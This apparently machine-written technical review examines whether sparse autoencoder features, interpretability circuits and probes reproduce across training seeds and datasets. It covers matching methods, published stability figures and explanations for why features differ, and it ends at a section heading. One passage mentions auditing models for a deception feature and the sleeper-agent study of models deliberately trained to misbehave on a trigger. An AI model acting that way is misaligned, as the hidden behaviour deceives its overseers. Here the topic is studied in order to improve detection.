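# Reproducibility of sparse autoencoder features, circuits and probes across seeds and datasets

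## What are features, circuits and probes, and when is one reproducible?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing its internal computations. Developers design a large language model's training, but they do not write the mechanisms it learns and mostly do not understand them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

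A feature is one of a learned set of directions in a network's internal state, and ideally it represents a single concept. A circuit is a group of network components that together carry out one behaviour. A probe is a classifier that predicts a property of the input from the network's internal state. Researchers find all three using procedures that involve random numbers, a sample of text and many human decisions, so a second run might not give the same result.

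### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers often study because it is small and public, an activation has 768 numbers. One can picture it as an arrow with a length and a direction in 768-dimensional space.

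Interpreting a network one neuron at a time works badly because single neurons often respond to several concepts with no apparent connection. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this a hypothesis and lists representations that do not fit straight directions at all. Even so, researchers now normally look for directions.

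To compare two directions $u$ and $v$, researchers use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths don't affect it, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96. In 768 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine within 0.1 of zero, so a cosine of 0.9 between directions from two separate experiments is very unlikely to be chance.

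### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned set. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write out the standard version. An encoder turns an activation $x$ of $d$ numbers into a code $z$ of $n$ numbers, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$:

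$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

A decoder then turns the code back into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + W_{\text{dec}}\, z$$

The $b$ terms are learned offsets. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how far the activation points in some direction, and the ReLU function sets negative results to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction. Many papers call a feature a latent. The full set of features in one SAE is its dictionary. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with a dictionary of 16 million features on activations from GPT-4.

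Without further constraint the SAE could use every feature a little on every input, which would explain nothing. The older remedy is a penalty in the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the sizes of all the entries in $z$, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. A case with one feature shows how this penalty makes the code sparse. If the feature's direction has length 1 and the activation lies along it with strength $a$, the loss is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. The penalty therefore sets weak features to zero. It also reduces every strong one by $\lambda/2$, a distortion called shrinkage. Barez and colleagues explain that training normally holds each decoder column at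 length 1 because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by making $z$ tiny and the columns long, without making the code sparser.

The TopK design drops the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$$

If the encoder produces 0.1, 2.3, 0.7 and 1.9 and $k$ is 2, the code is 0, 2.3, 0, 1.9. A ReLU encoder would pass all four numbers through, and only the penalty, applied over many training steps, would shrink the small ones to zero. In the 2024 tests by Gao and colleagues, TopK gave better reconstructions than the penalised ReLU design at equal sparsity. Later variants include JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature, and BatchTopK, which sets the number of active features for a whole batch of inputs instead of for each input. Barez and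 colleagues find no variant that is best everywhere.

Neither loss rewards an SAE for finding the concepts that the model uses. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering a particular underlying structure is a separate matter. The losses also don't reward a dictionary for resembling the one that another run would produce.

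### Circuits

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model should complete a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* to work out how GPT-2 small handles a piece of ordinary language. The task can be solved by finding the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

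Wang and colleagues argued that the model does roughly this, and they identified the attention heads that do it. Attention heads are components that move information between token positions, and GPT-2 small has 144 of them. "Duplicate token heads" act at the second "John" and detect that the name has already appeared. "S-inhibition heads" (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". "Name mover heads" then copy the remaining name to the output. With several supporting groups, their account includes 26 heads in seven classes.

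This is a circuit. In a graph of the model, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, a circuit is the subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The nodes can be attention heads, as here, or SAE features. To check a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, which means replacing those activations with other values, and see whether the model still gives "Mary" the higher probability. The choice of replacement values affects the result. The closer the isolated circuit comes to the full model's performance, the higher its faithfulness.

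The IOI circuit did well on several such checks but failed the hardest ones. Some of its heads, which Wang and colleagues named backup name movers, do little in the intact model but take over when the experimenter ablates the regular name movers. Which heads seem to matter therefore depends partly on which ones the experimenter has already removed. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, studies the IOI prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

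### Probes

An SAE finds features without any labels. A probe starts from a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. Suppose she wants to know whether a layer carries information about sentiment. She runs 1,000 film reviews through the model, stores the activation at the last token of each, and labels every review positive or negative. On 800 of them she trains a linear probe,

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

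where $w$ is a learned direction, $b$ a learned offset and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe then labels 190 of the remaining 200 reviews correctly, its accuracy is 95 per cent, and she concludes that sentiment is readable from that layer.

A researcher cannot conclude from a probe's high accuracy that the model uses the property being probed. Barez and colleagues note that a representation can contain information that no later layer uses, and that a probe may have learned something correlated with the property, such as word frequency. High accuracy may also come from the probe's own learning rather than from the representation, and researchers use control tasks to address this.

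### What can change between two studies

SAE training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changed only the seed, and got dictionaries that only partly overlapped. Many comparisons don't isolate the effect of the initial weights in this way, because a new seed often reshuffles the data too.

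GPT-2 small is one set of weights from one training run, with its own seed, and the 26 heads belong to that set. If OpenAI had trained the same architecture again from different initial weights, there is no particular reason why head 9 of layer 9, one of the name movers, would have moved names. The new model might still have learned the same algorithm. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where independently trained models arrive at the same algorithm in different internal forms, from strong universality, where the internal representations also converge. They judge the evidence for the weak version to be better.

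The data can also vary, whether it is the text used to train an SAE, the prompts used to find a circuit, or the labelled examples used to train a probe. A new sample from the same source is a small change and a different kind of text is a larger one, but even tiny edits can matter. If the names in the IOI prompt are swapped so that it begins "When Mary and John", GPT-2 small still answers "Mary". But *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traced partly different mechanisms for the two orders, which earlier work had pooled. When John comes first, the name mover heads find "Mary" through a feature that marks a name straight after "and". When Mary comes first, that feature no longer marks the right answer.

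The analyst makes the remaining choices: which layer to study, what value of $k$ or $\lambda$ to set, where to put the threshold for including a head, and what to count as success. Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the other one on 99.3 per cent of 100,000 IOI prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model. The gap presumably comes from the prompts and the scoring rule, since Wang and colleagues compared only the scores of the two names. Circuit results depend just as much on these choices. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined the IOI circuit and others, and found that small, reasonable-looking changes to the test often changed faithfulness scores significantly.

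### What counts as reproducing a finding

Researchers use "reproducible" to mean several things. In one sense, rerunning the same code on the same data with the same seed should return the same numbers, apart from rounding differences between hardware. If the numbers differ, there is a bug or an undocumented setting. Matching numbers are a good sign about the record-keeping but no evidence about the network, because the rerun also repeats any accident of the original run.

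Repeating a study with a new seed or a new sample tests whether the result was an accident of the original draw, while reaching the same conclusion by another method tests whether it was a product of the tool. The IOI circuit has passed one test of the second kind. Wang and colleagues found it by swapping activations between prompts along chosen paths. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* used SAE features instead, and its circuits agreed closely with the head-level account, apart from the complication over name order. But both studies used the same trained copy of GPT-2 small, so their agreement doesn't show whether a retrained model would contain the same circuit.

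These differences matter because a finding that holds in only one run describes that run, yet people usually present it as a fact about the model, as in "the model has a feature for deception." Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring AI systems for dangerous cognition among the field's goals, and Paulo and Belrose describe a hope among researchers of listing every feature in a model to check, for instance, that it will never lie. An auditor might search an SAE's dictionary, find no feature for deceit and report the model clean. If an SAE trained with another seed would have contained such a feature, she has learned something about her SAE but little about the model.

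Probes raise the same difficulty. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and others on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A simple linear detector separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly. Before relying on such a detector for a model that was not deliberately trained to misbehave, an auditor would want to know whether a detector fitted on different prompts would work as well. The 2026 survey lists judging a model's safety from probing results as an inappropriate use of probes.

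Instability also makes it harder to compare methods. If two SAE designs differ less than two seeds of the same design do, researchers can't attribute the difference to the design. Barez and colleagues say that few published comparisons have rigorously checked for this. Stability alone is not enough, because a feature can recur in every run and still have an inaccurate label, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out.

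The bootstrap is a standard tool for measuring agreement. It draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. It then reruns the analysis and repeats the process many times. The spread of the results approximates how much they would vary across fresh samples from the same source, but it does not capture variation from changing the seed or the method.

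The Jaccard index is the size of the overlap of two sets divided by the size of their union. If one run returns 26 heads and another 24, and 20 heads are in both, the union has 30 members and the index is 20/30, or 0.67.

This is easy for heads, because a head in a given model always has the same layer and index. Shuffling an SAE's features doesn't change what it computes, as Paulo and Belrose note, so feature 12 in one dictionary has no special relation to feature 12 in another. Researchers must first match the features of the two dictionaries, usually by the cosine between their directions, and decide how high the cosine has to be for two features to count as the same.

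## How many sparse autoencoder features come back in a second training run?

### Matching two dictionaries

Suppose dictionaries A and B come from two training runs and have three features each. Their directions have these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in A with the closest feature in B. A1 and A2 both match B1, with cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.80, and A3 matches B3 at 0.40, so the mean is 0.72. The mean depends on which dictionary one starts from. Matching from B to A gives best similarities of 0.95, 0.72 and 0.40, with a mean of 0.69.

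One-to-one matching uses every feature once and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. Thousands of features have too many possible pairings to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best one efficiently. Here it pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a mean of 0.64. It doesn't pair A1 with B1, the closest pair in the table, because A2's best remaining match would then be 0.30.

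At a threshold of 0.75, nearest-neighbour matching gives two matches and one-to-one matching gives only one. At 0.70, both methods give two.

Paulo and Belrose prefer one-to-one matching because it can't count a single feature in B as a match for several features in A. Its drawback is that computation time grows with the cube of the dictionary size, so four times as many features take about 64 times as long. On real dictionaries, the choice of method seems to matter much less than in the example. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share of matched features either way, and Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the two methods picked out nearly identical sets of features, with a Jaccard index of 0.978. The matching method therefore probably doesn't explain why published figures disagree.

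Most studies set the cosine similarity threshold at 0.7, which allows matched features to point up to about 45 degrees apart. This is still far above chance, since in 768 dimensions the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given feature would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15.

### Same data, different seed

Paulo and Belrose trained their main pair of SAEs on Pythia 160M, a small open model from the research group EleutherAI. They took activations from the sixth layer's MLP, which processes each token position separately. They gave each SAE 32,768 features and trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

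They then ran the Hungarian algorithm separately on the encoder and decoder directions. They called a feature shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. By this rule, 42 per cent of the features were shared. The cosines formed two clusters. Features with the same partner in both matchings had an average similarity of 0.72, and the others averaged 0.33.

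On Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent.

Training more SAEs recovers only some of the missing features. Paulo and Belrose trained nine on Pythia 160M and found that about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run had no shared counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42 per cent chance of turning up in another run, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight, so features must differ a great deal in how likely they are to recur. Gerasimov and colleagues also found this variation across 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. Many features came back in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, with an average reappearance probability of about 0.75. Paulo and Belrose also fitted a curve to the share of features found in only one run. It levelled off above zero as they added runs,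 though nine runs provide little basis for extrapolation.

The researchers had a language model describe each feature, then tested how well the description predicted which texts would activate it. Features found in more runs scored higher on average, but many features without a close match, which the researchers call orphans, also scored well. One orphan in the first SAE responded to definite articles and similar words in legal language, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1. The feature it was paired with in the second SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and the similarity between the two was 0.27.

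Feature overlap fell with larger dictionaries and, in TopK SAEs, with larger k, but rose with longer training. It was roughly constant across the middle layers of the model and lower in the early layers and the last one. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs seem to diverge as they get bigger. The figure for the larger Llama dictionary fits this, but Llama is also a different and much larger model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dictionary size.

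Earlier studies had found more overlap between seeds. Paulo and Belrose cite work that found over 90 per cent of features shared between GPT-2 SAEs trained with different seeds, and they point out that those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU with an L1 penalty. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), one of the studies they cite, compared features by nearest-neighbour cosines and judged that two seeds learned similar ones. Its dictionary began with 46,080 features, of which about 26,000 stayed active, so it was not obviously small, and architecture looks like the better explanation for that result. Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs only to preserve the language model's final output, without requiring them to reconstruct the activations, and these were quite different from one seed to the next.

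Ready-made SAEs may not come from independent training runs. Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. The DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose, in personal communication, that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. Another group had reported positive results from matching features between adjacent layers in Gemma Scope, and Paulo and Belrose think those results probably depended on the shared seed. Two SAEs may end up with similar features partly because they started from the same random directions.

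### How Song and colleagues reached 0.80

A more optimistic number comes from Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that the Association for Computational Linguistics published in revised form as *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They propose a score called the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ with $n$ features each,

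$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{n} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos(a_i, a'_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

where $a_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ and $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. In words, it is the mean cosine after Hungarian matching, so the three-feature example scores 0.64. The vertical bars discard the sign, which means that two opposite directions count as a perfect match. That is a generous rule for SAEs whose features can't have negative strength, because adding one direction and adding its opposite do opposite things to the activation.

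Song and colleagues trained seven SAE designs on layer 8 of Pythia 160M, with 16,384 features, 500 million tokens and three seeds. They repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 features and two seeds. The designs include Gated SAEs, which compute whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is, Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and P-Anneal SAEs, which gradually change the form of the sparsity penalty during training.

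| SAE design | PW-MCC, Pythia 160M | PW-MCC, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The headline figure of 0.80 is from the top row. Each entry is the highest PW-MCC that Song and colleagues found after trying up to six sparsity settings per design, so 0.80 is best read as what is attainable when tuning for consistency. For TopK on Pythia, the best setting was k = 20, the smallest value they tried. This agrees with Paulo and Belrose, who found more overlap at smaller k. But reconstruction improves as k grows, so a researcher who wanted accurate reconstructions would pick a larger k and could expect a lower score.

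The bottom row contradicts Paulo and Belrose, who found L1-penalised SAEs more stable than TopK ones. Dead features, which never or almost never activate, explain some of the gap. PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, and Song and colleagues found many more dead features in the L1 design than in TopK. Dead features get little training, so there is no reason to expect them to match features in another run, and they lower the average. The two groups also used different models and different versions of the L1 design. On Pythia, the L1 design did best at the strongest penalty tested, so it might have scored higher with an even stronger one. JumpReLU's rise from 0.49 to 0.74 between the two models is another reason not to treat any ranking as settled.

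PW-MCC also hides large differences between features within a dictionary. In the TopK SAE on Pythia, features that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 with their partners, while the most frequent ones averaged 0.96.

To test whether similar directions have similar meanings, Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 describe the features in matched pairs and then rate how alike the two descriptions were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. This supports using cosines, although the same model wrote and judged the descriptions. In one exception, both runs had a feature for the word "yellow" and the descriptions scored 9, but the cosine was well below 0.7, so a count based on the usual threshold would treat that feature as missing from the other run.

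Song and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data, for which they knew the true directions. When the SAE had as many features as there were true directions, PW-MCC followed the same trend as the similarity to the true directions and ended at about the same level. When they gave it 160 features for 80 true directions, the similarity was 0.95 but PW-MCC was only 0.77. The SAE had learned several good versions of the same direction, and which versions it learned varied by seed. An SAE can therefore have a low PW-MCC even when it has found the true directions.

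### Why a mean and a share don't compare

Song and colleagues' 0.80 is an average cosine and the 42 per cent is a proportion of features, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that they nearly doubled the overlap.

If every pair had a cosine of 0.82, the mean would be 0.82 and all of the pairs would pass a threshold of 0.7. If 40 per cent of the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the rest were just under 0.7, the mean would also be 0.82, but only 40 per cent would pass. So Song and colleagues' best result on Pythia is arithmetically compatible with a share slightly below the one that Paulo and Belrose presented as a poor result. Poor matches also contribute to the mean, even though they don't count towards the share.

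Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, computed both kinds of score on the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. The two scores ranked two of the configurations in opposite orders. One configuration had a mean nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.48, and 48 per cent of its features had a match above 0.7. The other had a slightly higher mean, 0.51, but only 7 per cent of its features had such a match.

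The definition of a match can matter even more. In the configuration where 48 per cent of features were above the threshold, only 1.7 per cent passed Paulo and Belrose's rule, which requires the encoder and decoder to give the same partner. The same set of SAEs therefore scored 0.48, 48 per cent or 1.7 per cent, depending on which of three reasonable measures of consistency was used.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives an average similarity of 0.376 for SAEs trained with different seeds on Pythia 70M. This score compares whole sets of features at once, so it can't be compared with numbers on either scale.

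The choice of score does not explain the whole gap between Song and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose. In Paulo and Belrose's main experiment, at least 42 per cent of features had the same partner in both matchings. Those features averaged 0.72 and the rest averaged 0.33, so the overall mean must lie between 0.49 and 0.72, below Song and colleagues' 0.82. Even this comparison is rough, because Paulo and Belrose's averages include the encoder as well as the decoder. Song and colleagues used half as many features, which should raise the overlap, but they also trained on far fewer tokens, which should lower it.

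### Predicting stability from one run

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of k more closely. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on layer 3 of Pythia 70M with three seeds, using 1 billion tokens and the same data order for every run. They called a feature stable if its decoder cosine with its nearest neighbour was at least 0.7 in both of the other runs. This rule is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder, but it requires a match in two runs instead of one.

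The share of stable features was 64 per cent at k = 64, 56 per cent at k = 128 and 3 per cent at k = 256.

Most of the dictionary was unused at k = 256. Only 21 per cent of the features fired at least 100 times in a test sample of 1.3 million tokens, compared with 97 per cent at k = 64. Dead features can't account for the whole collapse, because only about 16 per cent of the features that did fire were stable. Lim and colleagues also tried setting a separate threshold for each k, based on how similar random pairs of features were. That raised the share of matches at k = 256 to between 13 and 15 per cent, still far below the other settings. Activations at this layer have only 512 dimensions, so a code with 256 active features is barely sparse, and k = 256 may not reduce stability as much in a wider model.

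Training several SAEs to find out which features are stable takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tested whether stability can be predicted from a single run. They computed six statistics for each feature, including how often it fires, how strongly it fires and how much worse the reconstruction gets without it, and trained a simple classifier on them to separate stable features from unstable ones. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one, which is 0.5 for guessing. At k = 64 the classifier reached 0.869, while firing frequency alone reached 0.610.

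The best single predictor, at 0.816, was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a feature's direction and its ten closest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more likely to come back than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction, while different runs could learn different directions in a crowded region.

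Two checks by Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded features don't pass the threshold only because they have many candidates nearby. First, they randomly rotated the other dictionary, which preserves the crowding within it but destroys any real correspondence, and relabelled the features with the closest matches as stable. Crowding then did not predict which features were labelled stable (AUROC 0.501). Second, they compared when matched features fire. At k = 64, the activations of a stable feature and its best match had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with no more than 0.03 for the second-best match. The matched features therefore respond to the same tokens, though this doesn't establish that they play the same causal role in the model.

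The classifier worked well on larger models in the same family. After training on Pythia 70M, it scored 0.846 on Pythia 160M, where a classifier trained on that model's own labels scored 0.852. On GPT-2 small it scored 0.772, compared with 0.823, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics for the new model. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, worse than guessing. It also did poorly across stages of training, scoring at most 0.697 when they fitted it after 50 million tokens and applied it after 1 billion.

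The classifier would be useful for deciding which features to study first, but it can't entirely replace repeated runs, because getting the labels requires training several SAEs. The test was also somewhat easier than real use would be, because Lim and colleagues left out features that had a match in only one of the other two runs.

The stability levels that Lim and colleagues found may not generalise either. Their SAEs had a mean best cosine of 0.79 at k = 64. Jedryszek and Crook also trained TopK SAEs on the same layer of the same model, but their ordinary SAEs had a mean best cosine of at most 0.32, with fewer than 10 per cent of features above 0.7. The two measures are nearly the same, so the scoring can't explain such a gap. Jedryszek and Crook's dictionary was twice as large, at 16,384 features. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that this would lower the overlap, but probably not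 by so much.

Training length might matter more. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could label as clearly stable or unstable at k = 64, 15 per cent were stable after 50 million tokens and 76 per cent after 1 billion. They also suspect that using the same data order in each run made their runs easier to match. Paulo and Belrose kept the order the same too, so both studies may overstate how many features would come back if the data order also changed.

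## Why do features differ between runs, and does the difference matter?

### When two runs must agree

Song and colleagues adapt a theorem from sparse coding that gives conditions under which two SAEs must learn the same dictionary. Both SAEs must use at most k active features per activation and reconstruct every activation exactly. Both dictionaries must also meet the spark condition, which means that no two different codes with at most k active features produce the same activation. Given enough varied data, the two dictionaries can then differ only in the order of their features and the scale and sign of each direction. Such a dictionary is called identifiable, because the data determine it apart from these differences.

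In a small artificial test with 16 true directions in eight dimensions, three active at a time, TopK SAEs came close to this ideal. Their directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with an L1 penalty.

SAEs trained on language models don't meet these conditions. For a dictionary of $n$ features, the theorem assumes $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ suitably chosen examples. With 16,384 features and k = 20 that is about $10^{133}$, whereas Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. Fewer examples can be enough, since the artificial test used 50,000 where the formula gives 940,800, but the theorem then provides no guarantee. Real reconstructions are also inexact. The main TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 account for about 89 per cent of the variance in the activations.

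The spark condition fails if k is at least 2 and the dictionary has three directions in one plane. Suppose they lie at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. The activation (1, 1) can then be coded as either the diagonal direction at strength 1.41 or the other two at strength 1 each, and both codes reconstruct it perfectly. The SAE chapter of *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, describes another case, in which two true features always occur together and reconstruction alone can't reliably separate them.

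### Local optima

The simplest explanation for seed dependence is that the training loss is non-convex. It has many local minima, and training ends in one near the random starting point. Some of these minima give the same dictionary with its features in a different order, which matching features across runs corrects for, but others give different features.

Gerasimov and colleagues isolated the effect of the initial weights by giving every run the same activations in the same order. They varied the length of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. With longer training, the share of features that almost never reappeared in other runs fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 per cent, so unfinished training can't fully explain the differences between runs. The plateau doesn't show whether some runs got stuck in worse solutions or whether there are many equally good ones.

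A comparison of SAE designs suggests that the starting point matters mainly when the objective doesn't fully determine the solution. On the same GPT-2 layer, 9.8 per cent of features were unstable in TopK SAEs with 64 active features, but only 0.3 per cent in L1-penalised SAEs with about 62. Both designs have non-convex losses, so non-convexity alone doesn't produce much instability. The L1 SAEs explained less of the variance (83 per cent), and some of their stability may come from leaving out the parts of the activations that TopK SAEs handle differently from run to run. Song and colleagues also reported low scores for L1 SAEs on Pythia, so the result from one layer of GPT-2 may not generalise.

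### Splitting and merging

Another proposal is that concepts have no natural size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the added feature duplicated it.

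A cosine similarity of roughly 0.7 with the nearest feature in the smaller SAE separated the two cases. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had cosine similarities of only about 0.3.

Other features were finer versions of ones in the smaller SAE, and some were combinations. Leask and colleagues illustrate the combinations with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE can use nine features, one for each pairing of colour and shape, and represent it with just one. The larger SAE's code is sparser, although "blue square" is no more basic than "blue" and "square".

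To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions.

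These experiments varied the dictionary size, not the seed. Their results could explain seed dependence if two runs with the same number of features used them differently, for example if one split colours finely and the other split shapes. Larger dictionaries, which have more room for arbitrary splits, might then be less stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features rose from 6 to 47 per cent at layer 7 of Pythia 160M but fell from 22 to 9 per cent at layer 4 of GPT-2. A larger dictionary also offers more candidates for a match, which may hide some of the instability.

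### Concepts with no single axis

A concept may also need more than one dimension. Suppose it spans a plane, which SAE A represents with a horizontal and a vertical direction and SAE B with the same two directions rotated by 45 degrees. For the activation (3, 1), A's features have strengths 3 and 1, and B's have strengths 2.83 and 1.41. Both SAEs reconstruct the activation exactly with two features. The highest cosine similarity between a feature in A and one in B is 0.71, even though both pairs of features span the same plane.

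TopK training favors neither A nor B here, but an L1 penalty favors A, because A's strengths add up to 4 and B's to 4.24. If most activations lie near A's axes, the penalty will pull every run towards those axes, which may partly explain why L1 SAEs were so stable on GPT-2. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, the average penalty is the same for both.

In two dimensions, a rotation can lower the best cosine to 0.71, which just passes the usual threshold of 0.7. In three dimensions it can fall to 0.58, and in ten to 0.32, low enough for the feature to count as missing.

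In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that many concepts have this kind of structure. In activations from Llama 3.1 8B, days of the week lie around a loop, and ages, temperatures and colours lie along other curved shapes, which they call manifolds. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

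An SAE could represent such a shape with a small group of features that are all active everywhere on it, or it could tile the shape, with each feature covering one stretch. Across five SAE designs, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. Reconstructing a shape took many more features than the shape had dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features that responded to the last digit, firing on one year in every ten, and others that responded to the decade.

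*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers mathematical reasons for this fragmentation. Dalili and Mahdavi consider a concept that fills $d$ dimensions when the SAE may use only $k < d$ features for it. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$ on activations of length $t$, the number of directions must grow at least in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

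For a circle with one active feature, halving the permitted error doubles the minimum number of directions needed. An L1 penalty provably can also make extra directions worthwhile when the existing ones already suffice. For example, representing the activation (1, 1) with two axes requires a total strength of 2, but a dedicated diagonal feature requires only 1.41. This second result does not apply to TopK.

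Bhalla and colleagues suggest that different runs may choose different but equally valid bases or tilings of the same shape. Their main experiments compare designs, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, but don't test this across seeds. The explanation doesn't always predict low overlap. If two runs each place 32 evenly spaced features around a circle, every feature in one run will be within 6 degrees of a feature in the other (cosine similarity above 0.99). A multidimensional concept should look unstable only when an SAE covers it with widely spaced features. This might help explain why Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded regions came back more often.

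### Ninety-six runs on one layer

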